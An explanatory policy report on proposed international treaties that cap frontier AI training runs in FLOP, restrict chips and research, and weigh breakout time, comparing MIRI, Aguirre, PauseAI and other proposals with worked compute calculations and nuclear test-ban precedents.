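# International agreements restricting frontier AI training runs, chip stockpiles and breakout time

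## How advanced AI is built, and which steps an agreement could restrict

Proposals for international limits on artificial intelligence (AI) mostly target training runs, the large computations that produce the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. Each model is a neural network, essentially a very long list of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the network performs a task well, such as predicting text or writing code. States could agree to forbid training runs above a certain size, but they would also have to decide how to treat the steps leading up to such a run. A state that had already bought the chips, gathered the data and worked out the methods could carry out the forbidden run soon after leaving the agreement, or in secret while still a member.

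People want limits for different reasons. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, fears that developers will build systems far more capable than people, with aims that nobody can correct afterwards. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* outlines a draft treaty that would halt work on such systems, possibly for decades. The Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, also worries about loss of control and wants the United States and China to give methods of control time to catch up. Another concern is misuse. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists cyberattacks and the development of chemical and biological weapons among the harms that AI could make easier. Some people also fear an arms race, and the United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) warns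 of strategic instability that could bring major powers closer to confrontation.

Others reject such limits. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes President Donald Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, argues in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

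As of early December 2026, no treaty limits training runs. The United States and China have discussed an emergency mechanism for notifying each other of serious AI incidents, but it was not yet working in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). In September, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House covering internal controls and audits (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026).

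### From chips to a finished model

Developers train frontier models on thousands of specialised processors working together in a data centre. Because chips differ in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, about 990 trillion operations a second. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, up from about 100,000 two years earlier. Over the same two years, the power capacity of OpenAI's computing fleet rose from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes.

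Buying chips costs far more up front than running them. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the hardware used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, cost $800 million to buy. It puts the cost of the training run at only about $40 million, counting just the electricity and the value the hardware lost during the run, since the chips could be used for other work afterwards. So a state that buys the hardware under an agreement that allows ownership but bans the training run has already paid the larger expense.

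Computing capacity on this scale takes years to build and is hard to hide. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites the size of the data centres, their demand for power and the very few companies that dominate key steps in making the chips. But knowing that a data centre exists does not reveal who uses it. OpenAI rents nearly all its hardware from cloud companies, and the leading developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

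Training data consists of text, images, computer code, and examples that people write or grade by hand. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that the market for human labelling was worth $5 billion in 2023. Developers also generate synthetic data by running existing models, which requires chips too. They can collect and store data long before a training run, and files are easy to copy and move, so an inspector would have little to see.

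Algorithms include the design of the network and the method for training it. Better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given capability, but developing them takes no fixed amount of time. Staff accounted for between 29 and 49 percent of the development cost of the four models that Cottier and colleagues examined in detail. Experiments are the other large expense. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that about 10 percent of that went to the final training runs of the models it released. For two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were about 23 and 12 percent. The rest went to trial runs, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released.

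Cottier and colleagues had assumed a smaller overhead, with total computation at 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run, while Denain and Wu's figures imply roughly 4 to 10 times. However, Denain and Wu count a whole company's spending in dollars rather than computation. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so the multiple in computation is probably lower than theirs.

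Ideas may not show up as activity on chips the way experiments do. Sastry and colleagues note that researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with about as much data and computation as earlier work had used.

Pre-training is the long first stage of the training run, in which the network learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of data and picks up general knowledge and skills. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes runs that last months and occupy a large fraction of a company's computing power, which only a few companies can attempt, and only once or twice a year. Cottier and colleagues found that costs rose 2.4-fold a year from 2016, a trend that would take the largest runs to about $1 billion by the start of 2027. A run of that size uses a great deal of electricity in one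 place, but an outside observer would struggle to tell it from other heavy computing.

Post-training makes the general model more capable or better behaved. Developers show it examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* traces the present emphasis on reinforcement learning to OpenAI's 2024 model o1, which learned to reason step by step this way. Post-training can replace some pre-training. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, used less computation in its final run than the earlier GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* links this to the shift towards post-training. Developers can cut post-training short or extend it. It is also harder to recognise than pre-training, because reinforcement learning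 consists largely of running the model to produce attempts, which uses the chips much like ordinary use does.

That ordinary use is inference: running a finished model to get answers or work from it. A single answer takes little computing, but OpenAI serves around a billion people, and inference took about half of its computing in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Inference continues for as long as the model stays in service. A company's use of a model on its own premises is much harder to see than a public product. More computing during inference can also improve a model's answers. Rhodium Group explains that o1 gave better answers when it had more time, and so more computation, to think. A state with many chips could therefore get better answers from an old model without a new training run.

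### Measuring a training run

The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations, such as additions and multiplications, that it performs. Belfield puts GPT-4's training run at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, 10,000 times the figure for GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

A small calculation turns this into chips and days. An H100 performs at most 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP a second. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other, and Denain and Wu assume that pre-training on a close relative of the H100 reaches 15 to 35 percent of the maximum. Taking 25 percent, and 86,400 seconds in a day:

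9.89 × 10^14 × 0.25 × 86,400 ≈ 2.14 × 10^19 FLOP per chip per day

2 × 10^25 ÷ (2.14 × 10^19) ≈ 935,000 chip-days

A training run the size of GPT-4's would take about three months on 10,000 H100s, or about nine days on 100,000 if the larger group ran just as efficiently. Renting the chips at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $45 million, close to the $40 million that Cottier and colleagues estimated, using a different method, for the older chips OpenAI actually used. Because a few chips running for a long time can perform as many operations as many chips running for a short time, rules are usually based on the total number of operations, regardless of how long the run takes.

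Governments adopted this measure partly because a developer can estimate the FLOP of a training run before starting it. They would rather regulate dangerous capabilities directly, Belfield writes, but often nobody learns what a model can do until after training, or even after release. Computation also depends on physical chips, which a supplier can withhold, while data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share. Belfield reports that by 2024, 10^26 FLOP had become a standard threshold for extra scrutiny. One of his examples is a 2023 US executive order, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Crossing such a threshold triggers duties such as reporting and safety testing. A training cap would instead forbid runs above a set amount of FLOP.

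FLOP are an imperfect proxy for capability. Pilz, Heim and Brown's *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* describes how better algorithms and cheaper hardware lower the cost of reaching a given performance over time, so a fixed cap permits more capable models each year. Belfield concedes that his proposals would be much less effective if algorithms improved sharply or if developers learned to spread a run over many distant sites. GPT-5's smaller final run is a mild example of the mismatch between FLOP and capability.

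### What an agreement could restrict

An agreement could restrict training runs, chips, research or the use of finished models, and most proposals combine several of these.

MIRI would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP, a twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-4, and monitor those of 10^22 FLOP or more. It would also bar unmonitored facilities from holding more than 16 H100-equivalent chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025. Belfield would instead use chips as an incentive, letting countries import the most advanced ones only if they accept internationally certified rules on frontier AI.

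An agreement could limit research by prohibiting certain lines of work, as MIRI proposes, or by restricting the tools that researchers use. The AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, suggests in *How to pace the US frontier* that companies should be allowed to use AI models for AI research only some months, perhaps nine, after those models finish training. This is meant to slow the loop in which each model helps to build the next. The group designed the rule for American law but considers it promising for an international agreement too.

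Limits on how AI is used do not directly restrict how models are built. For example, Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping reached an understanding in November 2026 that humans must take part in military decisions involving AI, though no written statement from their meeting includes it, as VOA reported. But a rule about use can still limit training. Another option that AI Futures Project describes is to require companies to use all their computing power to serve outside customers, which would leave none for a new frontier training run.

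### The final step and the work before it

Proposals differ on whether an agreement should forbid only the final step or restrict preparatory work as well. The final step is the large training run, or other computation, that turns prepared chips, data and methods into a model beyond the agreed limit. Preparatory work is everything that shortens the final step without being part of it. Forbidding only the final step would restrict states less, because they could still study algorithms and build data centres for medicine or business. But it would also leave most of the effort legal. Denain and Wu estimate that about nine-tenths of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024 went on something other than the final runs. Even a complete stop to training would leave gaps, since AI Futures Project warns that companies could generate data during the pause and save it for later.

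Breakout time is how long a party would need to go from what an agreement permits to the result it forbids. The term is familiar from nuclear diplomacy, especially the 2015 deal with Iran, where it meant the time needed to produce enough material for one bomb. With AI, the forbidden result is a model. If an agreement bans the model but lets parties keep the chips, data and methods needed to train it, a party can start training at once. If the agreement restricts those inputs too, the party has to acquire them first, which takes longer, and the other parties will probably notice. A party might withdraw openly and then begin, or it might break out covertly while claiming to comply, in which case the others have only the time that remains once they find out.

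The level of a training cap partly determines whether an agreement restricts preparation as well as the final training run. Many experiments are training runs, some of them large. Under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, a laboratory could legally repeat a run the size of GPT-4's as often as it liked to test methods for a bigger model. Under MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP, each of those runs would use twenty times the limit.

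## The case for capping training runs and leaving most preparation free

The simplest agreement would forbid training runs above a set number of FLOP and leave states free to buy chips, collect data and study algorithms. Even the most permissive of the main proposals add other duties, such as reporting large concentrations of chips or submitting to audits. But several make the training cap the central rule and add other measures mostly to enforce it. Most of the arguments for restricting only large training runs come from these proposals.

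### Why restrict only the final step

A cap on FLOP gives states a single number to agree on. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) wants governments to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He argues that a prohibition needs definitions "as crisp as possible", and that computation can supply them because AI chips are scarce, expensive and hard to make. States can also apply the cap before a model exists. A government that waited to test the finished model might be unable to contain it, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*.

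Other indicators of danger are harder to measure or monitor than training computation. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the candidates. Nobody has a standard way to measure the quality of training data or quantify a network's design. The number of weights is easy to state and tends to rise with training computation, but outsiders can monitor the computation more easily. Tests of a finished model's abilities come closer to measuring what governments care about, but changing a test's wording can change the result significantly, and the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute has said that such tests cannot certify a system as safe. Two rival states would struggle to settle an accusation of cheating with them.

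Supporters also expect a cap to leave most of the AI business unrestricted. Aguirre writes that his limits would leave "plenty of room for an enormous AI and AI hardware industry". The campaign group PauseAI (2024) would exempt narrow systems, such as those that diagnose cancer from images. Ordinary computer users would notice little even if an agreement also covered chips. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* points out that an H100 AI chip costs about $40,000, so a phone or laptop that costs less than that is very unlikely to contain one.

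Whether existing AI services would continue depends on the level of the cap and what it covers. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's 2023 draft treaty would forbid states to allow the development, possession or use of models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Training GPT-4 took about twenty times that much compute. Read literally, the treaty would force OpenAI to withdraw GPT-4 and any larger models. PauseAI's limit applies to new training, so companies could keep selling existing models that had no dangerous capabilities.

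A cap is also easy to reverse. Governments can raise the limit at one meeting, while a country that has closed its chip factories and disbanded its research groups may need years to rebuild them. Aguirre would begin with a pause by American companies, and the United States would tell other countries that it might lift the pause if they refused to take similar steps. Later, an international agency could raise the limit if developers found ways to guarantee safety. The drawback is that chips and methods would keep accumulating under the cap and could be used as soon as it ended.

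The last argument is that leaving preparation free gives states less reason to cheat, because a cheater can expect only a short lead. Suppose China secretly began a forbidden run and the United States discovered it two months later. If American companies still had their data centres and staff, they could start their own run almost at once and finish about two months behind. If they had dismantled everything, China's lead could last for years. None of the proposals compared here makes this argument outright, but Aguirre's pause relies on something like it, since the threat to resume training means little without the chips to do so.

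This reserve has two weaknesses. The cheating state also has a reserve and can use it first, and a two-month head start might be enough. An article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, raises the possibility that a large enough lead in frontier AI would be lasting and decisive, in which case catching up two months later would not help.

### What the main proposals would ban and permit

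The proposals add other measures to the cap so that it can be enforced. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, start from the principle that any group of chips large enough to break an agreement must be under some form of control. A cap therefore requires some regulation of chips, and the proposals differ in how much.

Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty places few restrictions on preparation. Between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP, developers would have to show that they follow safeguards, which might include information security, risk assessments and outside audits. The treaty would forbid civilian and military AI systems above 10^24 FLOP, and human-level AI and superintelligence at any amount of computation. States would have to report where they keep large concentrations of advanced chips, but they could own as many as they liked. The draft defines "algorithmic improvement" but does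 not restrict it. A state could withdraw six months after giving notice, and nothing in the treaty would stop it from buying chips and preparing data during those months.

At the efficiency assumed in the previous section, a single H100 would reach the lower threshold of 10^21 FLOP in about seven weeks. Many university researchers would therefore need to show regulators their safeguards, even though the treaty does not limit research itself.

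Aguirre's caps are far higher. He would limit a model to 10^27 FLOP in total, more than any had used when he wrote in March 2025, and to a speed of 10^20 FLOP per second. Developers would report models above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP per second. Below the caps, he would regulate systems according to how far they combine autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system strong in all three would need official approval of a safety plan before training, and its developers would be liable for any harm it caused, even if they had not been careless.

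He would leave research free and set no quota on chip production. His main restriction on preparation is that chips in a cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP per second, roughly a thousand H100s, would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep working. By default, the governor would be the company that sold the chips. Countries outside the agreement would have trouble buying advanced chips.

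Aguirre's method of counting FLOP also affects which preparation is unrestricted. He includes the computation used to generate synthetic data, and if a developer trains a small model on a large one's output, the small model's count includes the large one's total. But when a developer trains several models and a person discards most of them, the discarded ones do not count. A laboratory could therefore run as many experiments as it wanted, each below the cap, and count only the model it kept. Miotti and Wasil count only operations on 32-bit numbers. Developers now do most of their training with 16-bit or smaller numbers, so this definition, taken literally, would miss most of a modern run. States would have to agree on such details before the cap meant the same thing to all of them.

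Scholefield and colleagues, in a paper published through the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that works on threats to human survival, propose a treaty with no fixed ban. AI safety institutes would set a threshold above which auditors would examine a developer's models, information security and internal management. An international network of the institutes could order a pause if it judged the risks unacceptable. This resembles a licence more than a cap, because a run of any size is legal as long as the auditors are satisfied. The proposal also relies on tests whose limits the same paper describes. Miotti and Wasil try to avoid that problem by making developers prove that a model is safe, so an inconclusive test counts against the developer.

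Some designs would reserve the largest permitted runs for a joint institution. Scholefield and colleagues describe a treaty by Tolga Bilge under which only an international laboratory could train models above 10^23 FLOP, and nobody could train one above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. *A Narrow Path*, a later plan by Miotti and others, would also channel frontier development through one international body. Aguirre endorses that plan but thinks it would take even more political will than his own proposal.

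*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Compute Pause Button, a system meant to make forbidden runs "logistically and technically infeasible" as well as illegal. Each high-performance chip would count its own operations and stop at a licensed limit until an authority granted its owner more. Governments would track chips from the factory onwards, license exports and set production quotas for manufacturers, much as the US Drug Enforcement Administration does for controlled substances. The system is still intended to pause training above a threshold and does not restrict research on algorithms, but it leaves little freedom to accumulate chips.

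PauseAI would leave preparation free for now. It would forbid training general models above 10^25 FLOP, or with more than a trillion weights, unless developers could guarantee that the models were safe. But it expects training to become so cheap that consumer hardware might one day be enough, so it would later consider limits on publishing new algorithms and improving chips.

The table compares these designs and includes MIRI's agreement as an example that restricts preparation heavily. The figures for *A Narrow Path* come from Koopmanschap and Barten.

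| Proposal | Forbidden | Monitored or licensed | Chips | Chip production | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil's treaty | Above 10^24 FLOP | Above 10^21 FLOP | States report large concentrations | No limit | No limit |
| MIRI | Above 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 FLOP of post-training | Above 10^22 FLOP | More than 16 H100-equivalents only in monitored facilities | Capped | Some lines of work forbidden |
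| PauseAI | Above 10^25 FLOP or 10^12 weights, unless safety is guaranteed | Above about 10^9 weights | Tracked | Factories inspected; limits on better chips possible later | Limits on publication possible later |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Above 10^25 FLOP (an example) | Use of each high-performance chip | Registered, with built-in limits; exports licensed | Quotas | No limit |
| Aguirre | Above 10^27 FLOP or 10^20 FLOP per second | Above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP per second | Large clusters need regular permission | No quota | No limit |
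| *A Narrow Path* | Above 10^27 FLOP or 10^19 FLOP per second | Above 10^25 FLOP or 10^17 FLOP per second | Registered | No quota | Aims to stop AI systems from improving AI systems |
| Scholefield and colleagues | No fixed figure; safety institutes can order a pause | Above a threshold set by the institutes | No limit in the main terms | No limit in the main terms | No limit in the main terms |

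Koopmanschap and Barten list 10^25 FLOP as the strict cap of the Compute Pause Button, which Koopmanschap helped to design. But the original paper mentions 10^25 only as an example of a ceiling in regulatory proposals, where crossing it leads to closer scrutiny.

The strict caps range from a twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-4 to fifty times GPT-4's compute. The highest caps are a thousand times the lowest, so they leave far more room for experiments.

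Because algorithms keep improving, none of these thresholds could stay fixed for long. Miotti and Wasil's treaty provides for a review at least once a year. Al Ramiah and colleagues would tighten the threshold whenever a model matched earlier performance with less computation. Scholefield and colleagues cite a suggestion that regulators revise thresholds every couple of months, which is much faster than treaty members usually reach agreement. Each reduction would also forbid runs that companies had been carrying out legally, so lowering a threshold may be politically harder than raising it.

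### Limits on speed

A limit on total FLOP restricts how much computation goes into a model, however long the work takes, while a limit on FLOP per second restricts how fast that computation can be done. Inspectors can estimate a data centre's maximum speed by counting its chips, but to learn how much computation went into a model they need a record of what the chips did over weeks or months.

A speed limit on data centres would slow a forbidden run without making it impossible. Take a site with a maximum speed of 10^19 FLOP per second, about 10,000 H100s, and a forbidden run of 10^27 FLOP:

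10^27 ÷ 10^19 = 10^8 seconds, or a little over three years

Real training is less efficient, and at 25 percent of the maximum the run would take nearly 13 years. A state could shorten this by spreading the work over many sites, so the limit is only as effective as the rules on connecting those sites.

Aguirre's speed limit applies to finished models when they run, and it has a different purpose. He worries that people could not supervise an AI system much faster than themselves, and compares the problem to running a company in which everyone else works at a hundred times the chief executive's speed. A cap on training does not address this, because a developer could train a model legally and then run a great many copies together as one system.

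Aguirre's starting limit of 10^20 FLOP per second is far too high to keep AI at a pace that people could follow. As a rule of thumb, a model that uses a trillion weights needs about two trillion operations to produce a token, which is a word or part of a word. One system running at the limit could therefore produce about 50 million tokens per second, far more than any group of human supervisors could read. Aguirre describes both caps as starting points that governments could adjust.

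### Nuclear test bans as a precedent

States have previously banned a final act while allowing the preparation for it. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It did not limit the number of warheads, plutonium production or weapons design.

The negotiators had hoped to ban underground tests too. But seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit sites in the Soviet Union. As War on the Rocks recounts, by early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was offering three inspections a year and the United States was asking for seven. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording. The numbers reflected how much doubt each government would accept rather than a technical calculation. Each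 inspection would reduce that doubt but also give the other side an opportunity to spy. The talks on a complete ban failed, and the treaty left out underground tests, the one category that required intrusive inspections.

The 1963 treaty ended atmospheric testing by its three original members and greatly reduced radioactive fallout. France and China did not join and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. The treaty did much less to slow weapons development. The United States and the Soviet Union continued testing underground into the early 1990s, and the Soviet stockpile grew well into the 1980s.

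Stopping all tests restricts designers more, because they cannot try out a radically new warhead, but existing weapons remain usable. After its last nuclear test, in 1992, the United States maintained its warheads with computer simulations and laboratory experiments. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids all nuclear explosions but has never entered into force.

An AI agreement could repeat the compromise of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which left underground tests unrestricted. Post-training is harder to recognise than pre-training, and if negotiators could not agree on how to inspect it, they might leave it out. Developers would then put more of their effort there. MIRI proposes a separate limit on post-training to close that gap.

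An effective cap on training runs would withhold the product itself, because a model does not exist until it is trained. A nuclear test ban does not do this, since a country can own a bomb it has never tested, and the United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without having tested the design. But a training run produces no signal comparable to the shock waves from a large underground explosion, which instruments in other countries can record. Other states would have to find the chips and work out what they were being used for.

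## The case for limiting chips and research as well

Other states could find a secret training run more easily if they already knew where the world's AI chips were. Under MIRI's draft treaty, nearly all of those chips would be kept in monitored buildings, and some kinds of AI research would be illegal. Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta published the draft in November 2025. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 condenses the draft's fifteen articles and describes how states might adopt them.

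### Why a training cap would not be enough

Under a training cap, developers could still find better methods, which would let them train a dangerous model with fewer chips. Inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips. MIRI cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a limit of 16 unmonitored chips would have to drop to one within about two and a half years to give the same protection. MIRI doubts that anyone could monitor home computers once they became powerful enough, and thinks it would be wrong to try.

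Steady improvement in algorithms would at least give states time to lower the cap on training compute. An advance as large as the transformer might come without warning, and an approach unlike today's neural networks might need little computation from the start.

The cap also depends on knowing where the chips are. Tracking only newly made chips would leave the existing stock unmonitored, and that stock is already large enough for forbidden runs. New chips will soon outnumber old ones, but the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, however small their share. Voluntary registration would not be enough either, because the United States and China would each suspect the other of holding chips back. Inspectors could not rely on tracking software, because the owner of a hidden chip could decline to install it.

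### The limits on training

The draft forbids training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Ideally this limit would be based on an estimate of how much computation superintelligence requires, but nobody has a reliable one. Developers can use small experiments to forecast how accurately a larger model will predict text, but these forecasts don't show what the model will be able to do, and they assume that methods and data stay the same. MIRI describes its choice as a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is too little to train superintelligence with the methods and data available when the treaty begins.

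MIRI set the limit below what many models had already used by 2025, although it did not consider those models dangerous in the relevant sense. It did so partly because it expected methods to improve during the one or two years the treaty would take to come into force. It also thought the best models might be close to dangerous abilities, such as helping novices make biological weapons or carrying out AI research by themselves. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in 2025, used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the limit. A run at the limit would cost only about $1 million.

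Existing laws are much more permissive. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and California's law on frontier models starts at 10^26. The draft would therefore ban runs a hundred times smaller than those California regulates. Some readers sympathetic to the treaty expect politicians to dismiss it for this reason. One could reply that legislators chose their thresholds for political feasibility, while MIRI started from safety.

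A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training, which here includes any further training of a model that existed before the treaty. In mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, many of them open-weight. States could not stop people from using models already on computers all over the world, but MIRI thinks states could prevent large modifications, which require many chips.

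Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval. The developer would submit the training code, the data and an estimate of the FLOP to an international technical body. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would check that the code used only methods on an approved list. Both would have to agree in writing before training began, so each government could in effect veto runs in the other's country. The technical body could examine copies of the model during the run and order a pause if its abilities looked worrying.

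The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a milder version of these rules. Under its *Article IV*, an international agency has 30 days to respond to an application, though it can extend the deadline. If it does not respond in time, the application is approved. The agency keeps information about declared runs confidential unless it finds a violation. The full draft instead gives the American and Chinese governments everything the technical body learns, which helps them detect cheating but exposes more of each developer's work to a rival power.

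MIRI picked 10^22 FLOP because models of that size had seemed harmless and because hobbyists would be unlikely to exceed it by accident. By monitoring runs above that level, the technical body could also see whether methods were improving despite the research ban. But the threshold is low for professional researchers. On the draft's assumptions about chip speed, a run at the threshold takes about 2,800 chip-hours, or less than $6,000 at $2 per chip-hour. A university group could easily spend that on one experiment, which could not start until two inspectors, foreign or domestic, were in the room.

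The draft counts the actual number of operations, at any precision, or their equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher. This closes a loophole in Miotti and Wasil's treaty, which covers only 32-bit arithmetic.

The head of the technical body could authorise training runs above the limits for self-driving vehicles, medical technology, safety tests and other uses he or she considered safe, unless the United States or China objected. People could also keep using existing models, such as those behind ChatGPT. MIRI did not restrict that use because, in August 2025, existing models did not clearly seem able to advance AI research much by themselves. If newer models can, the treaty would have to restrict inference as well, and it is harder to check what a model is being used for than whether somebody is training one.

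### The 16-chip limit

The limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites covers chips that are in the same place or networked together. It now counts their memory as well as their speed. Owners would keep their property. Large data centres could stay where they are, while smaller groups of chips would move into shared facilities, where their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

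The number 16 follows mostly from the limits on training. MIRI assumes that the chips do 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, and that they reach half their maximum speed. This makes each chip about four times as fast as under the more cautious assumption used earlier for GPT-4:

16 × 2 × 10^15 × 0.5 = 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second

10^24 ÷ (1.6 × 10^16) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or two years

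The table applies the same assumption to larger groups and adds the date by which MIRI expects states to have registered them.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^23 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Expected registration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 73 days | 2 years | Within 2 years |
| 64 | 2 days | 18 days | 6 months | Within 2 years |
| 100 | 1 day | 12 days | 4 months | Day 100 |
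| 1,000 | 3 hours | 1 day | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 3 hours | 1 day | Day 1 |

One reader of the draft objected that a limit of 16 chips was far too strict. The largest training runs had used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP without causing a catastrophe, and 16 H100s doing 16-bit arithmetic at half speed would take nearly 2,000 years to match them. Even if methods became ten times more efficient, 64 chips would still need about 50 years. The reader suggested a limit of 64, and another reader added that so few chips would also not have enough memory for a frontier run.

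The disagreement is about where to set the training cap. MIRI wants to prevent runs above 10^24 FLOP, a limit 500 times smaller than the largest runs. Someone with 64 chips could finish a run of that size in six months outside any monitored site, so if that cap is right, 64 chips is too many to leave unmonitored. Someone who thinks today's largest models are safe, and would set the cap near their level, has little reason to worry about runs of that size or groups of 64 unmonitored chips.

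Even a threshold of 16 chips leaves a gap in the rules on post-training. Sixteen chips could reach the 10^23 FLOP limit in about ten weeks, although a large model might take longer because it would barely fit in their memory. A forbidden project would be easier to keep secret for ten weeks than for two years.

Inspectors would also struggle to enforce such a low limit. MIRI thinks they could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. It is unsure about 1,000, and expects groups of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. MIRI admits states probably could not monitor 16-chip groups reliably. The draft still gives governments only 120 days to move every group above the limit into a declared site, although its own timetable allows two years for the smallest groups.

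Lowering the limit would make enforcement harder still, although the draft suggests that states might eventually have to lower it to eight. Another critic doubts that lowering it is sensible. If 10^20 FLOP turned out to be enough for superintelligence, a single H100 could train one in little more than a day, and no inspector could prevent it. In this critic's view, states should plan for the dangers they can control and accept that a treaty would fail if training took so little compute.

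### Tracking new chips

Monitoring would begin in the factory and continue until each new AI chip was installed in a declared site. A factory that could not be monitored would have to stop making AI chips. MIRI considers this feasible because so few companies are involved. TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and only ASML in the Netherlands sells the lithography machines that print them. China is building its own supply chain, but as a member of the agreement it would have to accept the same inspections.

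Treaty members could normally buy chips from one another. Sales of chipmaking equipment would need the agreement of both the United States and China, because a country could join, build factories and then leave. Those factories could keep producing chips for much longer than the few years a chip lasts. States outside the treaty would ordinarily get neither chips nor equipment, which would give them a reason to join. The United States and China could also limit how many chips the world makes each year, so that nobody builds up a large reserve.

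MIRI considered destroying all AI chips and closing the factories that make them. That would lengthen breakout time, but it would also end the useful work that existing models do. The draft relies on inspection instead.

### Banning research

The draft restricts research on making general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts work on training over many scattered sites and on designing and manufacturing better AI chips. It includes chip design because more efficient chips use less electricity, which makes a hidden data centre harder to notice. An international office would decide which projects could continue under supervision and which were forbidden. Members would have to stop their citizens from funding, publishing, teaching or hosting forbidden work.

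Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks, would remain legal. The boundary between permitted and restricted research may be hard to draw in advance. For example, the transformer behind today's general models began as a design for machine translation.

To enforce the ban, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in organisations that used to do AI research. MIRI estimates that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential to frontier models. Around 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. These numbers are small enough for governments to follow a good share of the important researchers. Large projects would also need chips, but a handful of people exploring a different kind of AI on ordinary computers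 might escape notice, as the draft acknowledges.

Nuclear weapons provide the main precedent for restricting research. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about building them is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. The courts have never settled whether this violates freedom of speech. The government sued the magazine *The Progressive* in 1979 to stop an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. AI research would be harder to restrict, since far more people do it and many of them publish their results.

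MIRI suggests that limits on research start with funding and publication, because most researchers want to keep their jobs and obey the law. Governments could also pay researchers to do other work. After the Soviet Union collapsed, an international centre found civilian work for Soviet nuclear scientists so that they would not sell their skills to other countries.

### A council of two

The United States and China would form the treaty's executive council, each with a veto, and could admit other members later. Both would continue to spy on possible violators with their own intelligence services, and the technical body would have to share all its information with both countries. Other countries could propose amendments, but only the council could adopt them. MIRI defends this arrangement because it reflects who leads in AI. The arrangement also lets the treaty change quickly. In an emergency,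 the head of the technical body could immediately tighten a threshold for up to 30 days without the council's approval.

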